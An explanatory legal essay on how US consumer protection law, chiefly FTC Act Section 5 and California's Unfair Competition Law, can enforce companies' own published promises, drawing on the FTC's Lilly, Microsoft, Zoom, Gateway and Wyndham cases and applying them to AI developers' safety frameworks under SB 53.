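# Enforcing AI developers' own safety promises: consumer protection law and California's SB 53

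## What US law requires of a company that publishes a promise

A company that publishes a promise about its own conduct can break US law by failing to keep it, even if no law required the promise. The rule comes mainly from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used Section 5 against companies that broke their privacy policies. Section 5 also applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), several of which publish plans for testing their models for dangerous abilities.

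A self-authored commitment is a promise that a company writes and publishes without a law dictating its content. Privacy policies began this way. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes them as largely voluntary, and as partly an attempt by the internet industry to head off regulation. In 1999, for example, America Online assured visitors that it did not give outside companies information about their individual visits. According to the law professor Allyson Haynes, only 2% of websites had any privacy notice in 1998, but virtually all of the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001.

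Lawmakers have since made publication compulsory in places. A federal statute of 1999 required privacy policies of financial institutions, and a California statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires one of any commercial website that collects personal data from Californians. Under Business and Professions Code section 22576, such a site also breaks California law if it fails to follow its own posted policy, either knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially. The company still decides what to promise. (California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies much the same idea to the safety plans of the largest AI developers.)

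Those safety plans, usually called safety frameworks, also began as voluntary documents. In a framework, the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it will add once a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. Capability tests take up much of these documents because the stricter safeguards apply only if a model reaches the developer's threshold. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Testers who put a question to a model once, without tools, may record a failure where a determined user with search tools and a hundred attempts would get a usable answer. Two developers can therefore both promise to test for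 dangerous abilities and mean very different amounts of work.

The obvious way to enforce a published promise is to sue for breach of contract, but courts have been unreceptive to such suits over privacy policies. In 1999 the lawyer Scott Killingsworth argued that a privacy policy was an offer, which users accepted by using the site. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government. Passengers who sued over this in 2004 and 2005 lost, mainly because they could not show damages. A federal court in North Dakota, ruling for Northwest Airlines, doubted that a broad statement of company policy was a contract and noted that the passengers had not alleged that they read it. Claims of promissory estoppel, a doctrine that protects people who are harmed by relying on a promise, have been no more successful, largely for lack of evidence that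 anyone relied on the promise. As Solove and Hartzog recount, this left enforcement to the FTC, which does not have to show that any particular customer read the promise or lost money because of it.

### Deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to the chairman of a House committee. It has three elements:

- A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Example: a shop posts a notice that it never sells customers' addresses, and sells them.
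- The FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably. Example: a few people may think that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark, but a bakery in Ohio can use the name.
- The representation must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. Example: a false claim about a car's brakes is material, and a false claim about who designed the dealer's logo almost certainly isn't.

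The FTC's examples of deceptive practices include failing to perform promised services and failing to meet warranty obligations, so a broken promise about a company's own conduct counts as deception. Customers will reasonably assume that a promise still on the company's website describes what the company does.

A claim can be express or implied. The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning. To find an implied claim, the FTC considers the whole document, how its phrases relate to each other, and the nature of the transaction, and it sometimes needs outside evidence of what consumers understood. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Accurate small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but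 it refused to excuse an advertiser that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and made other grossly exaggerated claims. It also allows opinions if the speaker honestly holds them and does not misrepresent their basis. An AI developer that writes "we believe the risk is low" would lose this protection if its own staff had concluded otherwise.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to mislead anyone. A company can mislead people even if it sincerely believed its statement, or meant to keep its promise but neglected to. Evidence of intent can make a case easier to prove, because the FTC presumes that a claim was material if the seller knew it was false. The FTC also does not have to find a customer who was fooled, because the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead. It treats injury and materiality as the same concept, reasoning that consumers who would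 have chosen differently without the deception have already been harmed. The agency therefore need not prove actual injury, as FTC attorney Lesley Fair (2019) notes in an outline for lawyers.

Materiality is hard to show when people don't read a document, and Solove and Hartzog note that the FTC faces a difficulty similar to the one that defeated the airline passengers. The FTC responds by presuming that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. The presumption for express claims draws on a Supreme Court remark that a business willing to advertise something probably believes consumers are interested in it. That reasoning suits a slogan better than a long technical document on an AI developer's website. The safety presumption looks more promising for a safety framework, though a developer could answer that nobody chooses a chatbot based on its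 biological weapons tests. Materiality may be easier to show for corporate customers, since some of them read such documents and the FTC judges statements aimed at a specialist audience by what that audience knows.

### Unfairness

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, whether or not the company has made a promise. Since 1994, the U.S. Code (Title 15, § 45(n)) has allowed the FTC to declare a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers; consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury; and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. A shop that leaves its customer database without a password could meet all three if thieves take card numbers and run up charges, since customers cannot inspect the shop's servers before they pay and the few dollars the shop saved would hardly outweigh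 the injury. The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but may not make it the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

The unfairness test is much easier to apply to stolen card numbers than to skipped safety tests. If a developer releases a model without the evaluation it promised and nothing bad follows, the FTC would have to argue that the omission was *likely* to cause substantial injury, and the skipped evaluation might have been the only source of evidence on that point. Deception is the easier charge because it concerns the difference between what the company said and what it did.

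### The evidence behind a claim

A claim can violate Section 5 even if it turns out to be true, because the substantiation doctrine requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before publishing it. The FTC reasons that consumers take such a claim to mean that the seller has evidence for it, so a seller with no evidence has misled them about that.

How much evidence a company needs for a claim depends on the kind of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that describes its evidence must have at least the evidence it describes. For example, an advertiser that says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it. If an ad implies more evidence than it states, the advertiser must have the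 evidence implied.

Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim does not cure the violation. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order should be. But the FTC will not delay a case while the company runs tests it should have run beforehand.

Suppose a developer announces that rigorous testing has shown its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. On the day of the announcement, it would need to have tests that specialists would accept as rigorous. An obvious objection would be that the testers had not tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. A safety framework is harder to challenge on these grounds, because a plan to run tests makes no claim about their results. The FTC would more likely bring the ordinary charge that the company did not do what it promised.

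### What the FTC can obtain

The FTC's traditional procedure begins with an administrative complaint, followed by a hearing at least 30 days later. If the agency finds a violation, it orders the company to cease and desist, and the company has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to set the order aside. The order itself carries no fine, but under the U.S. Code a company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. The statute caps the penalty at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, have raised to $53,088. At that rate, disobeying a single provision for a year could cost about $19.4 million.

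Nearly all of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in consent orders, settlements in which a company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting a violation. If the company later breaches those duties, the FTC can seek the same penalties. When the FTC wins a contested cease-and-desist order, it can also seek penalties from any other company that knowingly does the same thing, but since 1994 the statute has excluded consent orders from that power. Privacy lawyers still study the settlements closely, and Solove and Hartzog liken this to the attention given to statements by the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

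Until 2021, the FTC had a more direct way to recover money. Section 13(b) of the Act allows it to ask a federal court directly for a permanent injunction, and for decades many appeals courts let judges add restitution (paying customers back) and disgorgement (giving up profits). The FTC used this route against Scott Tucker, whom it accused of deceptive payday lending, and a district court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). According to Justia's summary, the Court held that Section 13(b) does not authorize this kind of monetary relief, because an injunction concerns future conduct and Congress had provided for monetary relief elsewhere in the Act, with conditions.

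Since the ruling, to recover money for a first-time violation of Section 5, the FTC must complete an administrative case, then file a second suit under Section 19 of the Act and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent (Congressional Research Service, 2021). So although deception requires no bad intent, getting money back for the people deceived comes close to requiring it. The FTC can still seek money under other statutes, such as the one on children's online privacy, and for violations of its rules on particular practices. A company that carelessly breaks a published safety promise would most likely face an order about its future conduct, and would pay only if it broke that order.

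### State attorneys general and California's Unfair Competition Law

Customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, but every state has its own consumer protection laws, and attorneys general have begun to apply them to AI. The law firm Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) cites advisories from the attorneys general of California and New Jersey on how existing law covers AI. Orrick expected states to fill the gap as the Trump administration rolled back federal AI rules.

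California's statute matters most here, because many of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the state. Its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), at Business and Professions Code section 17200, bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice, along with misleading advertising. Courts treat the three adjectives as separate grounds, or prongs:

- The unlawful prong borrows violations of other laws. A website that ignores its posted privacy policy breaches section 22576, and through it the UCL.
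- The unfair prong can reach conduct that no specific statute forbids, such as a cancellation process that wears subscribers down. California courts have disagreed about how to define it.
- The fraudulent prong is broader than its name. A statement likely to deceive the public is enough, without the proof of intent that an ordinary fraud suit requires.

The attorney general, district attorneys and certain city and county lawyers can seek up to $2,500 for each violation under section 17206 of the same code. That is a small fraction of the federal figure, but it applies to a first offense, even without an earlier order. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated one false statement to 10,000 customers as 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $25 million.

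Private plaintiffs can also sue under the UCL, but only for restitution and an injunction. According to the California Attorney General, they cannot recover damages or civil penalties. Since a 2004 ballot measure, they can sue only if they have lost money or property. A subscriber who learned that a chatbot's developer had skipped a promised safety test would probably have to show that they paid because of the promise, which someone who never read it could not do.

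## Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Zoom: how published privacy and security claims became enforceable

The FTC used mostly settlements to work out what a published promise commits a company to. Four settlements concluded between 2002 and 2021 show how it interprets such promises. It treats a general assurance about privacy or security as a promise of reasonable practice, and it holds a company to the literal meaning of a specific technical claim. It also does not let a company quietly replace a promise and apply the new terms to information that customers gave under the old ones. None of the four companies admitted breaking the law, so the accounts of their conduct below are the FTC's.

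### General assurances: Eli Lilly and Microsoft

Eli Lilly, the drug company that makes the antidepressant Prozac, ran a service from March 2000 to June 2001 that emailed subscribers reminders about their medication. They signed up on Prozac.com, where a link to the privacy statement appeared just above the "Submit" button. The FTC quoted the statement in its complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002). Lilly had written that it "respects the privacy of visitors to its Web sites" and that the sites had "security measures in place", including industry-standard encryption.

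On June 27, 2001, a Lilly employee emailed the subscribers to announce the end of the service. The employee, who had no experience with such work, had written a new program to send the email, and it put every recipient's address in the "To:" line. Each of the 669 subscribers could see the others' addresses and infer that they took Prozac.

Lilly's statements were probably literally true. The FTC never alleged that the encryption was missing, and a company can respect its customers' privacy and still make a mistake. The FTC's case was that the statements falsely implied that Lilly took steps "appropriate under the circumstances" to keep consumers' information confidential. Lilly had not properly trained its employees in privacy and security, had not supervised the employee responsible, and had not asked anyone experienced to check the program or test it internally first. These lapses also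 violated some of Lilly's own written policies.

The FTC accepted that Lilly had disclosed the addresses by accident. The violation was that Lilly's procedures fell short of its implied claim, and the email was evidence of those poor procedures. A company that had trained its staff and tested the program would presumably have had a good defense, even if it had sent such an email.

A vague sentence on Lilly's website led to much more detailed duties under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2002). Lilly could not misrepresent how well it protected consumers' information, and it had to run a security program, with named staff in charge, until May 2022. It also had to identify foreseeable risks (including poor training), review the program in writing every year and adjust it in response.

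Lilly paid the FTC nothing. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had asked the FTC to investigate, objected that the victims deserved compensation. Lilly did pay a group of states $160,000 over the same email, as E-TIPS reported in *Eli Lilly Fined for Accidental Disclosure of Personal Information* (2002). It also gave eight states assurances in nearly the same terms as the FTC's order, and these remain in effect although the federal order has expired, according to Eli Lilly's *Supplier Resources* page.

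In its next case, against Microsoft, the FTC did not allege that anyone's information had leaked. Microsoft's Passport service let people sign in to many websites with one name and password, and its Wallet feature stored their credit card numbers. Microsoft wrote on the Passport site that the service "achieves a high level of Web Security". A coalition of consumer groups complained to the FTC in July 2001. Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, said in a Microsoft (2002) interview that the agency then approached the company about how it described its privacy and security measures.

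In its complaint, *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC interpreted Microsoft's security claim much as it had Lilly's, as a promise of reasonable and appropriate measures. It alleged that Microsoft had failed to implement and document reasonable procedures to prevent unauthorized access, detect it, monitor the system for weaknesses, and keep enough records for a security audit. When the FTC announced the settlement, its chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act."

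An AI developer that published a general promise of careful testing could face the same theory before any of its models had hurt anyone, but it would be hard to establish what careful testing consists of. For Passport, the FTC could refer to an existing profession. *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation, Decision and Order* (2002) required an independent security professional to certify Microsoft's program every two years, using procedures generally accepted in the field, whereas Lilly only had to review itself. Practices for testing AI models for dangerous abilities are much less settled, so a developer could more easily argue that its testing was reasonable.

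A company with reasonable security practices can still have failures. In May 2003, five months after the Microsoft order took effect, a flaw became public that let any Passport user change the password on any other account. The FTC's staff investigated and decided that the flaw did not prove a violation. In a letter closing the matter, FTC staff (2004) explained that Microsoft had introduced the flaw before the order existed, had since begun security reviews of code changes, and was already installing measures that would have removed the flaw anyway.

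### Specific claims: Passport's records and Zoom's encryption

In the same letter, the staff were much stricter about particular statements of fact. Microsoft had written that Passport removed all its cookies (small files a website stores on a user's computer) when a user signed out, but one could remain to fill in the username next time. It had also written that Passport never tracked users' online activity, although the service kept a temporary log of sign-ins. The staff found that both statements violated the order. The staff also found a violation in Microsoft's statement that files from its personal finance program were unencrypted unless the customer also used Passport, because the files were encrypted either way. Microsoft had already corrected or withdrawn the statements, and the staff took no further action.

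The original complaint contained similar charges. Microsoft had published a detailed description of the information Passport collected, which the FTC took to imply that it collected nothing else. But Passport also kept, for a limited time, a record of the sites each user had signed in to and when, which customer service staff could link to a name. Microsoft had also advertised purchases with Wallet as "more secure", when most customers got identical security without it. The FTC argued only that Microsoft had described these practices wrongly, not that the practices were unreasonable.

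The clearest example of this literal reading is the FTC's case against Zoom, the videoconferencing company. Zoom's website advertised "End-to-end encryption for all meetings". With end-to-end encryption, only the participants hold the keys needed to decrypt a conversation, so even the company carrying it cannot listen. Zoom had explained the term in much this way in a white paper of January 2019. But the FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Complaint* that Zoom's own servers, some of them in China, held keys that would have let the company see and hear its customers' meetings, except those that customers hosted on their own servers.

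Zoom apologized in April 2020. Its chief product officer wrote that the company had never intended to deceive its customers, but had used the term "end-to-end encryption" differently from its commonly accepted definition. This would not have been much of a defense, because deception does not require intent and customers would have assumed the usual definition.

Zoom had also claimed to encrypt meetings with 256-bit keys, when it used 128-bit keys. A longer key is harder to guess, but 128 bits is not a weak length. The FTC noted that the National Security Agency accepts it for information classified as secret and reserves 256-bit keys for top secret material. Zoom could perhaps have argued that its key length was reasonable, but that would not have answered the charge that it had misstated the length. The FTC's third deception charge concerned recordings. Zoom said it stored them encrypted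 once a meeting had ended, but it kept them unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

The FTC used Zoom's own marketing to show that encryption mattered to customers. Zoom had repeatedly given encryption as a reason to choose its service, and in 2017 it cited customer feedback that encryption was important to businesses. It also told prospective customers who wrote to ask about security that it offered 256-bit, end-to-end encryption. An AI developer that promotes its safety testing to corporate buyers would create the same kind of evidence.

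Zoom had also made general assurances, including that it took "security seriously". The FTC listed lapses at odds with this, such as running software that was a year or more behind on security updates, but none of its five charges relied on the general assurances. It could rely on specific false statements instead, which are easier to prove.

The remaining two charges concerned a July 2018 update to Zoom for Mac computers. Apple's Safari browser had begun asking users for permission before a link could open another program. The update, which Zoom described as "Minor bug fixes", secretly installed software that bypassed this prompt on more than 3.8 million computers in the United States. The software stayed on the computer after a user deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app. The FTC charged that bypassing the safeguard was unfair and that the description of the update was deceptive. The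 law firm ZwillGen noted that the FTC had not alleged any tangible harm to consumers, such as a data breach.

Under the FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2021, Zoom has to run a security program for 20 years, and its contents are far more specific than Lilly's were. Zoom must:

- review all new meeting software for security flaws before releasing it;
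- scan its networks for vulnerabilities every quarter, and fix serious ones within 30 days or record why it has not;
- try to break into its own network at least once a year;
- obtain an outside assessment every two years from an assessor whom the FTC approves, and who may not rely mainly on the word of Zoom's managers.

A senior manager must also certify each year that Zoom is complying.

Zoom paid nothing, however, and did not have to tell its customers that its claims had been false. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement for reasons like these, in dissents published with the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020). Rohit Chopra objected that small businesses that had signed long contracts because of the encryption claims would get neither refunds nor a way out. (About 88% of Zoom's 600,000 paying customers had ten or fewer employees.)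 He also doubted that the order would change much, since Zoom had already agreed to similar terms with New York's attorney general. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter objected that the order covered security but not privacy more broadly. The majority answered that seeking more would probably require long litigation and that a court was unlikely to grant it.

### Changing a promise after customers have relied on it

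According to the FTC, Lilly, Microsoft and Zoom each made a claim that was false while it was on the company's website. The case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, also raised the question of what happens when a company changes its promise. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp.* (2004), the FTC quoted the company's 2001 privacy policy: "We do not sell, rent or loan any personally identifiable information". The only exception was for customers who gave explicit consent. Gateway also promised never to give anyone information about children under 13, and to notify customers of any material change to the policy so that they could opt out.

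In April 2003 Gateway began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and genders. On June 20 it posted a new policy that allowed it to give contact details to "reputable companies". It did not tell existing customers, and it kept renting out information it had collected under the old policy. It suspended the rentals around July 1, after earning $4,608.

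The rentals before June 20 were an ordinary broken promise, and so was the failure to notify customers. The later rentals were harder to classify, because Gateway's website now disclosed that it shared contact details. Despite this disclosure, the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was an unfair practice. The FTC had to identify a substantial injury, and its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) cited unwanted mail and telemarketing calls. That seems a fairly low bar, and a judge might have required more, but Gateway settled.

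The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required Gateway to give up the $4,608. It also barred Gateway from sharing the old information, or applying any later material change to information it already held, unless the customers concerned actively agreed. This went further than the original promise, which had only let customers opt out. Howard Beales, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said when the FTC announced the case, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway could still set new terms for new customers.

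The rule fits personal data better than it fits safety testing. Gateway's customers had handed over something in return for the promise, and Gateway still held it. People who read an AI developer's safety framework hand over nothing comparable. The closest parallel might be a developer that sold a business a year's access to a model under one set of testing promises, then deleted some of them and stopped doing the tests. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the change was likely to cause substantial injury. It would have a simpler case if the developer had promised to announce changes and then made one silently, since that would be plain deception. (SB 53 has its own rule on modifying a framework.)

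### Whether settlements amount to law

While the Gateway settlement was open for public comment, Visa wrote to the FTC about the requirement that customers actively agree to changes. A statute required financial companies only to let customers opt out, and Visa was worried enough about a settlement with a small educational company to ask the FTC to make clear that the stricter standard did not apply to financial companies. FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret that statute and that the remedy was appropriate "under these circumstances", which in effect gave Visa the disclaimer it had asked for.

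Legal scholars have since argued over which of them had the better view of what a settlement is. Solove and Hartzog contend that the FTC's settlements are functionally equivalent to common law, the rules judges build up case by case. By 2014 the agency had issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and only one had produced a judicial opinion. Companies had little reason to fight, since a first violation rarely brought a fine, but their lawyers studied the settlements. Chris Wolf, for example, read every order as soon as the FTC issued it, to learn what conduct the agency considered illegal and what it considered good practice. Solove and Hartzog also found that the FTC's standards had grown steadily more specific, as judge-made rules often do. The progression from Lilly's order to Zoom's, which came after their article, fits that pattern.

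The main objection is that settlements are not precedent. Solove and Hartzog accept that a consent order is technically a contract between the FTC and one company. Michael Scott wrote that the FTC seemed to bring its data security cases at random, and that its complaints and orders gave other companies little guidance. Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick argued that companies might lack fair notice, the constitutional requirement that a party be able to know its conduct might be unlawful. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, also criticized the case-by-case method, though mainly for competition cases. Rybnicek and Wright's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014) made that criticism and called for formal guidelines instead.

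The FTC has the power to write general rules on unfair and deceptive practices but, according to Szoka (2014), abandoned it after Congress added procedural hurdles in 1980. In the Zoom dissent, Chopra urged the agency to use that power again and restate its past data protection orders as a rule, because companies that break a rule can owe money for a first violation. Chopra also wanted the FTC to litigate more, partly because a contested order, unlike a settlement, can expose other companies to penalties.

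The critics seem right about the law, and Solove and Hartzog seem right about how companies behave. Judges make common law after hearing both sides, but nobody argued the company's side before a judge in these four matters. The orders record only that the FTC had "reason to believe" the companies had broken the law. A court would very likely still accept the FTC's literal reading of specific claims, since a false statement about a product's features is the standard example of deception. The FTC's reading of Lilly's privacy statement is somewhat less secure, because a court might not agree that "respects the privacy of visitors" implies anything about staff training. Of the three, the rule from Gateway depends most on the company's decision to settle.

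The FTC still uses settlements, and in December 2025 it published a proposed consent order with a company that sells software to schools. One question in its lawsuit against the Wyndham hotel chain was what such settlements can prove against a company that refuses to settle.

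## FTC v. Wyndham: promised security and unreasonable security

In June 2012 the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers had stolen its guests' card details three times. The FTC charged that Wyndham's privacy policy was deceptive and that its security was poor enough to be an unfair practice. Companies in this position had almost always settled, but Wyndham fought, and its case became the first fully contested FTC action over data security.

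No court ruled that Wyndham broke the law by breaking its privacy policy. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled only on the unfairness charge, and Wyndham settled later that year without a trial on either charge. Both rulings in the case came at an early stage, when judges must assume the FTC's allegations are true, so the account of Wyndham's conduct below is again the FTC's.

### The privacy policy and the three thefts

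Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. It required each hotel to buy a particular computer system for reservations and card payments and to set it up to Wyndham's specifications. These systems stored guests' names, addresses, card numbers, expiration dates and security codes. They all connected to Wyndham's network, which it ran from Phoenix, Arizona.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit quoted the privacy policy in its opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Wyndham wrote that it protected customers' information "by using industry standard practices" and made "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain firewalls, which block unauthorized connections to a network. It also made the more specific claim that its websites used 128-bit encryption to protect card numbers and other confidential data, but it added that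 "guaranteed security" does not exist.

According to the FTC, the hotels' systems stored card details in plain text, and no firewalls separated those systems from Wyndham's corporate network or the internet. The user name and password for remote access to at least one hotel's system, developed by a company called Micros, were both "micros". Wyndham knowingly let another hotel connect a computer whose operating system had not received a security update in more than three years.

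In April 2008 hackers broke into a Phoenix hotel's network. From there they guessed user names and passwords until they got into an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took details of more than 500,000 accounts and sent them to an internet domain in Russia. Wyndham had no adequate inventory of the computers on its network and took almost four months to discover the breach.

Hackers returned in March 2009 and took the card details of about 50,000 people. Wyndham noticed two months later, after customers complained about fraudulent charges, and then found malware from the first attack on the systems of more than thirty hotels. Hackers got in again late in 2009 and took the card details of about 69,000 more people. Wyndham learned of that breach only in January 2010, from a credit card company. The FTC put the total for the three attacks at more than 619,000 customers and at least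 $10.6 million in fraud.

### The deception charge

The FTC read Wyndham's privacy policy as a promise of reasonable and appropriate security, as it had read Lilly's and Microsoft's. Wyndham asked the federal district court in New Jersey to dismiss both the deception charge and the unfairness charge. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, Judge Salas (2014) refused to dismiss either.

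Wyndham's main defense to the deception charge was that it had promised nothing about the hotels, where the hackers had found the card details. The hotels were separate businesses. The policy defined "we" to exclude them and covered information only "to the extent we control" it. But the policy also stated that it applied to "hotels of our Brands located in the United States". Salas thought a reasonable customer could take the promises to cover the hotels' data as far as Wyndham controlled it, and the FTC alleged that Wyndham controlled a good deal of it. How customers would actually have understood the policy was a question of fact that she could not settle without evidence.

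Wyndham also objected that the FTC had not alleged what security was "standard" in the hotel industry. Salas replied that this would lead to an odd result, in which a company could tell the public that it followed industry standards but the FTC could not file a complaint about that statement until it had issued regulations on the subject.

That was enough to let the charge proceed, but a trial would have been harder for the FTC, which would presumably have had to prove what hotels normally did at the time. Wyndham could also have argued that its encryption claim was true, since it described the company's websites and the thefts were from the hotels' systems. Salas stressed that she was not deciding whether Wyndham was liable, and that her ruling did not give the FTC a "blank check" to sue every business that had been hacked.

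Wyndham then got permission to appeal before trial, but only on the unfairness charge. The Third Circuit therefore mentioned the deception charge as background and noted that it was "not before us on appeal". The deception charge stayed with the district court until the settlement ended the case.

### How the broken promise entered the unfairness charge

On appeal, Wyndham argued that poor data security could not be an unfair practice. The Third Circuit rejected this argument and used the company's privacy policy at two points in its reasoning.

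Wyndham cited a dictionary to argue that a practice is unfair only if it is "not equitable" or involves injustice or deception. The judges thought it made little difference whether the law required this, because Wyndham's alleged conduct would qualify anyway. As they described it, Wyndham had used its privacy policy to attract customers who cared about privacy, spent too little on security to keep its promise, exposed those customers to financial injury, and kept the profits.

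The policy also came up under one of the three conditions for unfairness, that customers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. In the district court, the FTC argued that guests could not have protected themselves by booking with another chain, because Wyndham had told them its security met industry standards. Wyndham never disputed this argument. The Third Circuit found it plausible and said the policy was therefore "directly relevant" to whether Wyndham's conduct was unfair.

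A company would not necessarily reduce its legal risk by promising nothing. The judges noted an argument that customers could not have avoided the injury even without a misleading policy, because people who care about privacy may have no practical way to consider it when they pay by card. They left the question open because neither side had raised it.

Wyndham made two other arguments that could matter for AI developers. It argued that a business does not treat customers unfairly when it is itself a victim of criminals. The court answered that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm by a third party, and that it would be particularly implausible to call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. Wyndham also argued that if the FTC won, the agency could regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets for being "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels". The court called this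 alarmist, and added that a supermarket should hardly be immune if it left out so many banana peels that 619,000 customers fell.

The court did not say whether the three statutory conditions are all that the FTC has to prove. Wyndham's law firm, Ropes & Gray, suggested in *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015) that the FTC might also have to show that a company acted deceptively or committed some other misconduct. If a court adopted that view, the outcome of an unfairness case could depend on whether the company broke a promise.

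### Fair notice

Wyndham's remaining argument concerned fair notice. Under the Due Process Clause, the government may not punish someone under a law if a person of ordinary intelligence could not tell from it what is prohibited. The Third Circuit read Wyndham's briefs as arguing that the FTC had never said which security practices a company needed, not that Wyndham had no warning that poor security could be an unfair practice. Wyndham claimed a right to know the required practices with "ascertainable certainty".

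Courts had applied that demanding standard when they deferred to an agency's interpretation of a statute or regulation. An agency that receives deference can choose any reasonable interpretation, even if it is not the best one, and its choice may depend on technical expertise or on who is president. Companies cannot easily predict that choice, so they need a clearer warning. When judges interpret a statute themselves, they look for the best reading by familiar methods, and a company's lawyers can do the same in advance.

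Wyndham had undermined its own claim to the higher standard. The FTC had recently defended its authority over data security in an order in its case against the medical laboratory LabMD, and Wyndham did not want the courts to defer to that order. The Third Circuit counted seven occasions on which Wyndham had argued that nothing the FTC had issued on the subject deserved deference. The judges reasoned that if they owed the FTC no deference, as Wyndham argued, they would have to interpret Section 5 themselves, and Wyndham was entitled to notice only of what the statute meant.

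The fair notice requirement is easy to meet for a civil statute that regulates business. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court *could* find its conduct unlawful.

The court relied mainly on the statute's unfairness test to find that Wyndham had fair notice, and it described that test as a cost-benefit analysis. The test weighs the probability and expected size of the harms that customers cannot avoid, given the company's level of security, against the costs that customers would bear if the company invested in stronger security.

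For example, suppose a missing firewall gives hackers a one in ten chance each year of causing $10 million in fraud. The expected loss is $1 million a year, and a company that could have installed the firewall for $50,000 would have little defense. If the firewall cost $900,000, the company could not be sure how a judge would rule. The court accepted that borderline cases like this would arise, but held that due process does not require a rule precise enough to eliminate them.

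As the FTC described it, the case against Wyndham was not close. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points and no encryption for certain customer files, rather than weak versions of them. The judges wrote that after the second theft, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could rule against it. They did not decide whether its security had failed the test.

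The court then considered what the FTC had published before the thefts:

- A guidebook for businesses, from 2007, recommended firewalls, strong passwords, regular security updates and a plan for responding to breaches, and suggested that companies consider encrypting sensitive data. It did not say that Section 5 required any of this. The court thought it could still have helped Wyndham to see that its security might fail the test.
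- The FTC had also issued four or five complaints against other companies over unfair data security. The court gave these real weight, because the commissioners vote on each complaint and a company can see what they consider unlawful. It compared the allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, and all five of the CardSystems allegations had a close counterpart. Both companies, for instance, had stored card data in a vulnerable form and failed to use strong passwords.
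- Consent orders got much less weight. The court agreed with Wyndham that they were "of little use" for working out what Section 5 requires, because the companies admit no liability and the orders mostly set out what they must do in future.

The federal appeals court's ruling gives some support to Solove and Hartzog's view that the FTC's settlements amount to law, because it held that companies can learn from the FTC's complaints even though no judge has ruled on them. But the detailed security programs that lawyers study closely are in the orders, which the court discounted. The judges were also uneasy about expecting ordinary businesses in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. When they asked whether the agency had ever told the public to read them, its lawyer could not give an example. This did not help Wyndham, because it had not claimed to be unaware of the complaints.

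Salas had also rejected the fair-notice argument, citing one piece of evidence that the Third Circuit did not use. She pointed out that Wyndham wanted the case dismissed for lack of a standard even though its own privacy policy referred to "industry standard practices" and "commercially reasonable efforts." A company that has told its customers it provides reasonable security can't easily claim that nobody could know what that means.

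The Third Circuit's lower standard has probably become more important since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Judges must now interpret Section 5 themselves in every case, as Wyndham had argued they should in its own.

### The settlement

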